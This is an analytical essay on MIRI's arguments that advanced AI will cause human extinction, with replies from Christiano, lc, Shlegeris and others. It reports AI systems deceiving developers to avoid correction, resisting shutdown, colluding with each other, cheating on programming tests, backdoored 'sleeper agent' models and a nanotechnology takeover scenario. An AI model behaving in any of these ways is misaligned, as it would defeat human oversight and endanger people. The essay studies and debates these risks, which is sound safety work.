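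In 2023, people were still discussing whether MIRI had given up. A MIRI employee called the idea silly but accepted that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares saw a technical research agenda promising enough to focus on personally or to make the institute's overriding priority. Another participant said that both men would have reported working on such an agenda every day in 2020, but that neither would in 2023. Agent foundations research had continued, with some interruptions from staff changes and a move to remote work. The rumour was therefore wrong about the institute, but it had some basis in what the two leaders were doing. MIRI later made policy and communications its top focus.

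### Objections to the framing

Many readers who agreed that the situation was bad still disliked dignity as a goal. One said it amounted to giving up and doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Another later wrote that the post had given them serious mental health problems for several months. The post motivated others. One reader concluded that they could not leave the problem to the experts and decided to try to solve alignment.

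These reports show that the post affected people very differently. They come from people who chose to comment, so they can't be used to judge whether it discouraged more people than it recruited. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that reactions varied and did not recommend the framing to everyone, advising people instead to try several attitudes and keep whichever one helped.

The LessWrong user landfish proposed a replacement for "death with dignity" in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, published the same month. Landfish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy and objects only to the mindset. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, so it suggests giving up. "Playing to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which draws could still win the game and plans for one of them,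 even if it is unlikely.

Several commenters thought this came too close to the reasoning Yudkowsky had warned against. Magic players can often work out what their outs are, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive, and someone who stakes everything on one of them may ruin others they haven't thought of. One commenter expected a hundred people without shared leadership to work at cross-purposes. Another compared the situation to a program with unknown bugs, where the sensible thing is to tidy up the code.

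In response, landfish agreed that nobody should bet on a comforting but unlikely assumption, and said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. But landfish thought the greater danger was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had admitted to losing some motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A commenter answered that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the slogan "play to your outs" could do harm overall even if it helped most of the people who adopted it.

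Both slogans can also lead people to overlook whether a better chance of survival is worth what they give up for it. One commenter noted that an action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%, and that a player who cares only about winning never asks whether the gain is worth it. Someone who counts dignity points can make the same mistake, because an extra bit earns one point whether it adds a tenth of a percentage point or 17. The score also leaves out the action's downsides, so people still have to compare the gain in probability with everything else they value.

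Which slogan helps someone probably depends on whether they are more prone to false hope or to despair. One commenter had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, but did not want to feel that way every hour while working. The commenter expected many people to do better by thinking about outs day to day.

A better slogan would not have satisfied critics who rejected the estimate itself. The "death with dignity" post prompted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, whose author had already made private notes about a pattern in Yudkowsky's career, in which he held one dramatic and confident belief about technology after another and the older ones turned out to be wrong.

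## What reasons did MIRI give for expecting catastrophe?

Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a reason to trust his estimates less, but they don't show where his argument goes wrong. He set out the argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay published in June 2022, two months after the "death with dignity" post. He introduced its 43 numbered points as a poorly organised list of rants, which he published because he had repeatedly failed to write something better. But many of the points depend on one another, and most fit into a chain of eight steps with a time limit.

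Two weeks later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepting about half of the list and disputing most of the rest. Around April 2026 the LessWrong user lc went through the points again in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* and compared them with the AI systems of that time. Many of the best objections come from these two responses.

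### What Yudkowsky asks for, and what he does not claim

Yudkowsky's minimum standard for alignment amounts to a significant chance that anybody survives. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to that chance, and that a project that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited attempts, and he is pessimistic because he expects them to have neither. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, in which each artificial neuron passes its input through a simple function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that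 carries the training signal poorly through many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects humanity to have only the equivalent of sigmoids when it faces superintelligence.

The essay assumes two ideas, which MIRI explains in the introduction to an edited version on its website. Orthogonality is the idea that a system of any intelligence can in principle pursue any goal, so greater intelligence does not make it kinder. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to do the same things, such as gathering resources and removing rivals. In *The Problem*, MIRI says these reasons could lead an AI to use up the matter and energy that people need to survive, or to get rid of humanity because people could build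 a competing superintelligence. MIRI adds that even an AI that did not see people as a threat might multiply its machinery so fast that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

Orthogonality is a claim only about which minds are possible, not about which ones a particular training method will produce, as one commenter on lc's review pointed out. Some readers take it to mean that an AI's goals will be more or less random, and the commenter was answering another who thought that present systems, which learn largely by imitating people, had shown it to be false. Because orthogonality doesn't predict what training will produce, it cannot support a high probability of ruin by itself. Yudkowsky still has to show that actual training will go wrong.

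### AI will pass human ability

Yudkowsky bases this step mainly on observation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to copy. He also argues from learning theory that a better reasoner could learn much more than people do from the same evidence, because one bit of new information can rule out up to half of the possibilities a reasoner is considering, weighted by their probability. MIRI later added that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting more processors is easier than widening the human birth canal to make room for larger brains.

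*The Problem* also claims that once AI can do a task at all, it becomes far better than every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards. When MIRI posted the essay on LessWrong in August 2025, a commenter objected that this was false of Go, chess, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that it exaggerated. Go programs took about eight years to go from playing reasonably well to playing far better than any human, and chess programs took about forty.

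Delays of that length would matter a great deal for safety, but they do not cast doubt on this step. Christiano agrees that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman" and that there is probably no strong technical barrier near the human level. Other critics dispute the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several who point to diminishing returns and physical limits. Their arguments are also mostly reasons to expect slower progress, and AI could surpass human ability even if progress is slow.

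### A hostile superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky usually illustrates how an AI might defeat humanity with a scenario involving nanotechnology. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines the size of bacteria. They spread through the atmosphere, get into people's bodies and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a minimum, because something smarter than him might find a better method. Nobody has built such machines, so he relies on theoretical analyses of what physics allows.

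MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, getting through about two hundred years of thought every week. It argues that they would beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up as much as thought, but replies that the designers of space probes already replace many tests with planning and simulation, and that a fast thinker would do this with everything.

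Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if an extremely powerful unaligned AI were already running. But he doubats that such an AI would arrive in a world like today's. He expects that before any AI can build nanotechnology, weaker ones will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a similar view held by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects many groups to build AI gradually, so that people could use good systems against any that went rogue.

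Yudkowsky answers that there may be no good AIs. If nobody can align any of these systems, twenty superintelligences with different goals would do better by cooperating with each other than with people. They might check each other's promises by examining each other's code, which people could not do reliably. This answers LeCun only if Yudkowsky is right that all of them would be misaligned, so it relies on the steps that follow.

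### Alignment must work on the first critical try

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Such an AI might be able to design nanotechnology and have permission to build it, or be able to get onto the internet and make something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure on this try, because they would be dead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that practically all of the real danger comes from this, and he returned to the subject in a May 2026 post with "oneshotness" in the title.

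If someone builds an AI that could kill everyone, someone has to run it for the first time, so this step is true almost by definition, but that doesn't mean the first try will fail. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often moves from saying that alignment must work on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, to saying that nobody can learn anything useful before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test remedies on them. Christiano thinks the real trouble is that nothing forces companies to solve alignment before they go ahead, which makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

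Yudkowsky took up this kind of objection in the discussion under MIRI's essay in 2025. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers learn a lot from the baby dragon, but only about a dragon that the army can still defeat. It makes no difference if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day. At some point the keepers have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that could destroy them, and they get only one chance.

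Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, replied that this shows only that the lessons might not carry over. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though the two places differ. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky would have to say which differences between weak and strong AI matter. Shlegeris thought the most worrying case was an AI already working against its developers, because it would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

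In response, Yudkowsky supposed that two dozen things change between the last harmless system and the first dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve of them and foresee another six, but discover the remaining six too late. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how a careful project could fail but not how likely that is.

Another commenter compared cars with satellites. Crash tests are good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. Engineers can test every part of a satellite in a vacuum chamber, but that doesn't reproduce weightlessness, the radiation in orbit or the effect of many years there. People in the discussion could all agree that there will be a first critical try but disagree about whether AI is more like the car or the satellite.

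### Safety learned in harmless conditions must carry over

Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes do no harm, and rely on that training still working when the AI can do real damage, because they cannot let it kill people and then penalise it. They also cannot avoid the problem by using the AI only in familiar situations. Nobody can practise the tasks that Yudkowsky thinks would save the world a million times, so an AI that could do them would have to go far beyond its training.

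He also expects many problems to stay hidden until late. At some level of ability, an AI could work out that it should look aligned to avoid being changed. If we know nothing else about when this will happen, he suggests assuming that half of the other problems will appear earlier and half later. The later half would then first appear in systems that can already deceive their developers. The even split is a guess from ignorance rather than a measurement, and the later share would be much smaller if deception turned out to be one of the last problems to appear.

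Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the remaining problems are, and that solving it would let them go on to study the rest. Yudkowsky had already accepted that people could try to bring out such problems early, but he doubted that they would think of all of them, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still worked later.

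The two also disagree about how far the training has to carry over. Christiano sees no sign of a drastic leap, because developers keep training their systems as ability gradually increases. As lc puts it, developers only need the methods that worked on GPT-5.2 to work on GPT-5.4, not the ones that worked on GPT-3. Christiano also predicted in 2022 that AI would take on impressive technical projects by learning many smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them, with a lot of human involvement at first. lc thinks this describes the systems of 2026 well, and that it makes their real work much more like their training than Yudkowsky expected.

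A commenter on the review objected that danger may not rise smoothly even if ability does. Several models in a row could be harmless because none could get away with anything. The next, though only slightly more capable, might be able to cheat on its safety tests, tamper with the training of later models and copy itself elsewhere. So gradual progress protects people only if something visibly goes wrong with an earlier model.

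### Training on outward behaviour does not fix inner goals

Training changes an AI according to what it does, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI might be helpful because helping is its goal, or because it has a different goal and expects its developers to change it if it isn't helpful. Its training score would be the same in either case. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen goal into a network, or for checking that it is there.

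Christiano accepts much of this theoretical argument. He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it care about the reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI could score well with a very wide range of motives.

Yudkowsky's best-known support for the step is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. Christiano finds animal breeding a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least within the range of behaviour we see in humans today. MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but says both find simple solutions that just about work and then build on them. The comparison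 with evolution rests on a single case, and the argument about scores does not depend on it.

MIRI also cites Anthropic's January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents," in which researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model did not reveal them during evaluations and calculated, though not very competently, when to lie so that its developers would release it. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden aim can survive testing, but not that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers put the instructions there themselves.

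lc agrees with Yudkowsky that training on a score does not produce an AI that pursues the score, and thinks that the language models of 2026 bear this out. But lc draws a further conclusion from it. If these models are collections of habits that worked in training, then arguments about an AI that single-mindedly maximises something do not apply to them, unless MIRI can show that more capable systems will become like that.

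### Human feedback is not a reliable measure of alignment

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why having people rate an AI's behavior will not be enough to correct its goals. People make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also have learned their mistakes. And a sufficiently capable AI could get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the ratings.

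There is direct evidence for the point about mistakes. As MIRI notes, systems trained on human ratings tend to flatter and to put style over substance. The point about taking control is theoretical and concerns much more powerful systems, but Christiano broadly agrees with it. He thinks there is probably no reward we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could. He puts more hope in rewards that become smarter alongside the AI in training.

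He is also more hopeful about people checking an AI's work, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Yudkowsky replies that people in the 13th century could see the full design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it depends on physics they did not know. He thinks human minds are so poorly understood that a superintelligence could likewise manipulate people in ways they would not understand.

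In April 2026 lc found AI systems much better than lc at spotting security flaws in software, but thought lc could have followed almost everything they did if given an explanation. This supports Christiano in cases where the AI is only faster and more patient than the person checking it. Yudkowsky had a harder case in mind, where the AI uses principles that nobody else knows or is trying to mislead the person. A commenter added that even if people could in principle understand a superhuman design, they might need months or years to do so and might not have that long.

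### Abilities generalise further than alignment

Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to situations outside its training when its good behaviour does not. If its abilities failed there too, it would not be very dangerous. When an AI has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and training corrects the reasoning behind them. Training does not similarly correct a goal that fits the developers' wishes in every training example and differs from them everywhere else. A competent system could consistently pursue any of countless goals, whereas there is roughly one right answer to how the world works.

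MIRI again relies on abstract reasoning, along with the history of our own species. Human intelligence developed on the savannah and proved good enough for Moon landings, while people became less devoted to having as many descendants as possible.

Christiano agrees that an AI will learn an accurate picture of its environment more robustly than it will learn to be nice. But he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalisation too sloppy to support several steps of inference. He thinks the relevant questions about machine learning are subtle and mostly unanswered, and that researchers could learn a lot about them before anyone builds a dangerous system.

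People disagree about how well the abilities of present systems generalise. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could build a system able to drive only red cars, because any method that works for red cars works for blue ones. lc replied that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that those skills then improve much faster than the rest. If so, developers might be able to train an AI for safety research without making it equally good at taking over the world. One commenter disagreed, saying that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that each generation improves across the board. Another thought that the training of OpenAI's early reasoning models had done little to improve them on other tasks, and so expected slightly slower progress than before. None of them tested Yudkowsky's main claim, because none compared how far abilities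 generalise with how far good behaviour does.

### Accepting correction conflicts with pursuing a goal

A badly aligned AI would be much less dangerous if it let people correct it or switch it off, a property that researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since an AI can hardly achieve anything once someone has switched it off. He compares training an AI to be corrigible to training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer in training, but it would probably go back to ordinary arithmetic on new problems. The alternative is to build an AI that needs no correction because it wants exactly what people would want on reflection, which he considers far too complicated for a first attempt.

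The conflict arises only if the AI is goal-directed. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long, complicated projects will be goal-directed, because it has to keep returning to its objective whenever something gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no human-like desires but finds another way to win if an opponent blocks its plan. An AI that worked like this in the real world would treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle. MIRI also notes that people who thought ChatGPT did not seem goal-directed tended to find it bad at long tasks, and argues that the two observations are connected.

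Yudkowsky also counts MIRI's failure to design a corrigible agent as evidence. Christiano gives this very little weight because he thinks MIRI would also fail at the large majority of problems that established research fields routinely solve.

Current systems also seem to count against the step. lc observed that the AI agents of April 2026 could take on a huge range of tasks and would still follow new instructions given partway through. One commenter answered that these agents do not yet pursue anything very consistently, and that the conflict should appear as they become more capable. That may be correct, but the commenter could not say when the conflict would appear, so it is unclear how capable an obedient AI would have to be before it counted as evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

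### The time limit and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thought that a single developer who accepted all of this and refused to run a dangerous system would gain very little time, because computer chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better methods. Two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, he expected five others to be able to do it too. He argued that building only weak AI would not help either, comparing it to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

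He concluded that whoever first built AGI would have to use it for a pivotal act, an action that would prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He was not recommending this, and he chose it because it slightly overestimates how capable the AI would need to be. A weak AI could not carry out a pivotal act, and an AI powerful enough to do so could also kill everyone, so its builders would have to align a dangerous system.

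Yudkowsky says that no AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out a pivotal act, though many people have hoped for such a "weak" act. He reasons that stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power, and that if it took only a little, people could do it now without AI. His only other evidence is that nobody has managed to name an example.

Christiano considers the whole idea misguided. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. He also points out that a company able to destroy the world's chips by force could impose any other policy it liked, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to restrict chips by ordinary means would be an unusual success, but he gives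 it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

Yudkowsky regards Christiano's smaller measures as far too weak, because they don't stop the most careless developer. Who is right depends partly on how long AI is very useful before it becomes deadly. The measures would have time to add up over several years, but not over a few weeks.

### How the case changed after 2022

Bensinger wrote his 2023 post on the basic reasons for expecting catastrophe partly because "AGI Ruin" was long and focused on specific technical problems. He asks readers to imagine all the written plans that would achieve something superhumanly difficult, such as running a human brain on a computer at high speed, and to pick one at random. He argues that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because plans that succeed at very hard tasks usually involve gathering resources and removing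 threats. On this account, the danger comes from the task, whether or not the AI is self-aware.

Human plans are mostly safe because they are weak and because their makers have a lot in common. Bensinger expects present methods to produce AI whose plans are more like random plans than human ones. He admits in a footnote that real machine-learning systems are not much like either. This is a large concession, because the argument supports a high probability of disaster only if real systems' plans are close to random ones.

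He also argued that complex new software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect, and that secure versions of programs arrive long after insecure ones. He thought this was enough to cause great concern before considering anything specific to AI. His outlook also depended on how much time was left, and he said he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

Bensinger was also the main author of *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed. It reduces the case to five claims: AI will not stop at the human level, superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will be the wrong ones, the result will be lethal, and governments can prevent this by halting development. It also says that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

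The 2025 book makes much the same case for general readers and illustrates it with a fictional story about an AI called Sable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides the book's central claim into four smaller claims that must all be true for it to hold, starting with the claim that present techniques can produce superintelligence. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but said the book left out counterarguments he considered critical. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They called the book the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom, though their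 title suggests they thought that case was unfalsifiable.

lc makes a related complaint about the 2022 essay. Phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" do much of the work in it, and Yudkowsky can always say that a given system is not powerful enough to count. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that someone may know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc answers that some of his opponents did predict the path fairly well, and that this is a reason to take their view of the landing seriously.

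Some parts of the 2022 argument have become less important. Nanotechnology is now only an illustration. *The Problem* mentions very small machines and engineered microorganisms as things a superintelligence would probably develop, but the argument requires only that it would find some way to win. Pivotal acts have almost disappeared. The edited version of "AGI Ruin" mostly calls them "pivotal uses", and *The Problem* asks governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a developer to do this with an aligned AI. MIRI has kept the reasoning behind pivotal acts, which is that a cautious company that halts its own work does nothing to stop the others.

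It is less clear how much of MIRI's case still depends on a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Shlegeris thinks that *The Problem* assumes one without saying so. If AI about as good as people at programming and research existed for several years before far more capable AI, everyone could see what was coming. Researchers could study how such systems become misaligned and use them to work on alignment. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. According to an estimate in another comment in the same discussion, a three-year period of this kind would make a takeover about three times less likely.

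A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* answered that the distinction would waste space in a short introduction, because both cases probably end the same way. Yudkowsky uses his dragon to make the same point. But *The Problem* also says that developers will have "little time to iterate", which is true only if progress is fast. If takeoff is slow, MIRI can still argue that there will be a first critical try, but it has a weaker case for expecting that try to fail.

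lc saw no sharp jump in ability up to April 2026, even though AI companies were already using their models heavily in their own research. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects progress to be gradual and predictable until an AI can do research on its own, and then to jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it, because it would be difficult to stop at a system only slightly better than people. If so, the years of gradual progress would come before the point at which Shlegeris hopes to have time.

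## Why did MIRI expect each research programme to fail?

"AGI Ruin" makes a general argument, so a reader could accept much of it and still hope that some research programme would succeed. In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares explained why they expected each of the main programmes to fail. They gave their reasons in conversations that MIRI held with other researchers in late 2021, in the "death with dignity" post, and in Soares's July 2022 post, "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge".

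For nearly every plan, Soares asked whether it would keep an AI aligned through a "sharp left turn", when the AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. He wrote most of the verdicts as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. Few of the researchers saw their dialogue before he published it, so their replies in the comments are a useful check.

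In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that he was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the part of the problem that mattered most, not because he found the problem extraordinarily hard.

### Training on human feedback

AI companies commonly have people rate an AI's behaviour and then train it to behave in ways that get high ratings. In November 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed a simple version of this with Yudkowsky. Shah imagined an AI that drafts replies to tweets and emails while its users say which replies are good. After practice on many such tasks, it might go on doing what people want when the tasks become dangerous.

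Yudkowsky objected, as he did again later in "AGI Ruin", that people can label the AI's behaviour reliably only while the AI is too weak to fool them. He expected its abilities to carry over to dangerous tasks, but not its willingness to accept correction. The only remedy he knew was to train the AI for tasks too small to make a difference.

Shah saw no particular reason to expect this method to be safe, but no strong reason to expect it to fail either. He pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's own reasoning about red and blue cars, training can carry over to cases it never included. Soares replied that abilities and values differ in this respect, because nearly every problem an AI solves rewards effective thinking, while very few contain information about what people value. Shah answered that internet text contains a lot of this information, and that training on human ratings is not far removed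 from people's values.

Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, had suggested to Soares that each correction in training would make an AI a little more capable and a little better behaved. Soares expected many of the AI's abilities to come from sources other than these corrections, just as most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An AI that learned through its own thinking could become much more capable without anyone correcting its goals.

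Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Anthropic also trains its model Claude on a written constitution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* connects the constitution with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they first learn from. A model that already understands "helpful" and "harmless" can follow principles that use those words.

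The extra reinforcement learning caused trouble at first. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests and that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. In 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. He now thinks the memo has aged badly, because Anthropic removed most of Opus 4's deception before release and solid evidence shows that developers can manage such problems as they scale up training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger agrees that most current language models are fairly well aligned, but he thinks the problems that remain are hard.

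These results are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than they may appear. Soares wrote in 2022 that he did not expect language models to find ethical questions harder than other questions, and that he expected little further warning before the dangerous stage. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore compatible with his view, but doesn't support it. Leike's evidence is more relevant to whether developers can learn from their mistakes. So far they can, but they have only worked with systems whose mistakes people survive.

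### Building trustworthy systems from weaker ones

Paul Christiano has worked on ways to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors. In iterated amplification and distillation, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a weak AI. Together they are slow, but they do better than either would alone. Developers then train a new AI to give the same answers quickly, and the person uses copies of the new AI to answer harder questions. If each new AI is as trustworthy as the slow process it imitates, repeating these steps could produce a very capable AI that people can trust.

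Yudkowsky gave the detailed objections in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation of September 2021. He expected the quick AI to differ from the slow process in places, because gradient descent copies imperfectly. He had also never seen a plausible account of how small thoughts that people can check would add up to a large result that they can't check but can still trust. His test was a design for nanotechnology. He did not see how people could get from the numbers inside a network, which they can look at, to a design they had reason to believe was safe.

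Another participant suggested that the AI could explain its design and people could check the explanation with help from other AIs. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could fool or manipulate anyone who read its arguments, so people would need to know that it was aligned before they could safely read them. The participant answered that no superintelligence was needed, because people would design the technology themselves and use AI only to speed up steps they already knew how to check.

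Yudkowsky objected that the plan would be too slow to compete. He compared it to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car, and expected someone using stolen code to end the world about 50 years of research before this approach could catch up. He also thought that an AI whose every action people understood and approved would be too weak to save the world. In April 2022 he wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. Even so, he considered Christiano one of the few people attempting foundational ideas, and thought that with ten more like him "something might go right".

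This verdict combines a technical doubt with a forecast about speed, which assumes that the safe method would be far slower than the unsafe one. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the 50 years. AI companies have since taken up the general approach. Google DeepMind, for example, has a team for "amplified oversight", according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

### Finding out what a model knows

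Christiano's later programme, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is meant to get an AI to reveal what it knows but does not report. Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The AI may know about the theft while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. In ELK, developers train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions truthfully using the AI's internal knowledge. They could ask the reporter whether the AI was planning to deceive them and, if it was, train the AI to stop.

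Soares thought this would fail at the sharp left turn. If the AI gained new abilities through its own thinking, developers might have no training step in which to correct it. Its concepts might also become unintelligible to the reporter. He imagined researchers who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learn to decode vision, but whose tools become useless when one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. A reporter that could keep up with the AI would have to be extremely capable itself, and developers would then have to keep it honest.

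Christiano replied that his group already looked for ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as by searching for good plans internally, working out better ways of thinking, or designing new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. He argued that an AI that was aligned up to that point would want to remain aligned, so it would be careful about new ways of thinking too. He also planned to update the reporter at every small step of training. He found "sharp left turn" too vague to test a method against, so he asked Soares to describe a particular kind of thinking for which this approach would fail.

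One commenter answered that stating the problem clearly might be the hardest part, in which case researchers who worked only on clearly stated problems would never reach it. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer who is fixing a known weakness that the real danger is unknown weaknesses. He said he had not yet seen a set of alignment methods that survived every specific objection and failed only for this vaguer reason. The commenter largely accepted his reply. The exchange shows that Soares had not identified a case that would defeat ELK, but it does not show that ELK works, and Christiano did not claim to have a solution.

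Work on elicitation has continued elsewhere. A paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tested methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without human supervision. It used new datasets meant to reflect the difficulties such methods would meet in practice.

Chris Olah of Anthropic works on interpretability, which tries to explain what the numbers inside a neural network are doing. Yudkowsky called Olah exceptional for working towards anything important, but expected him to get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky thought developers would have a picture of some interesting pattern in one layer when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them, and that even a clear warning would not tell them how to build an AI that wasn't plotting. Shah answered that they could look for situations in which the AI behaved badly and train it on those. Soares supported interpretability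 research, but thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked after the sharp left turn, the AI happened to be built in a way that let people aim it, and people understood it well enough to do so. He doubted all three. *How hard a problem is alignment* discusses Olah's diagram of five possible levels of difficulty for alignment. Interpretability is now a standard part of company safety work, and Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its audits before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, though a model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

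### Using AI to do alignment research

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, debated whether AI could solve alignment if the problem is too hard for people. Ngo argued that evolution had shaped people to survive and compete but had hardly shaped them to do science. An AI trained mainly on science might therefore reach Einstein's level in science well before it was equally good at taking over the world. During that interval, it could help with alignment. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, Ngo also expected narrow AI to surpass people in many types of research, and hoped to train it by rewarding good work on limited tasks.

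Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought that an AI with very modest general intelligence, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. A system that had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns might even prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without thinking very deeply about mathematics. But he thought alignment research would require an AI to write code for other AIs and understand human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He told Shah that an AI could not be strong enough to do this work and still be too weak to pose a threat.

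He suspected that the plan seemed attractive only because people kept it vague. They imagine the AI designing world-changing technology when asked how useful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He challenged Shah to say what the AI would actually do.

As examples, Shah suggested that an AI could label the parts of a neural network with short descriptions, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs that would make another AI behave badly. He also mentioned literature reviews, though he doubted that these were what Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky said that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on human assistants to write them. He thought an AI that could produce a complete theory of alignment would be powerful enough but would kill everyone. He placed Shah's main examples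 between these two extremes. He had a long list of similar ideas himself, and thought that if he could test 60 of them and the usual 5% worked, he would have three. He still expected these to reveal dangerous plans without giving anyone a way to prevent them.

Shah agreed that it was useful to separate these versions. But he said that doing so showed they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align systems of the present kind, not about AI assistance. This seems right about his own examples, which Yudkowsky called insufficient rather than too dangerous to try. The objection about dangerous thinking applies instead to Ngo's more ambitious AI scientist.

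Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among separate AI services, each too limited to pursue goals of its own. Soares thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that was itself an AGI. He also expected that developers who did not limit their AI would end the world before people with narrow services could save it.

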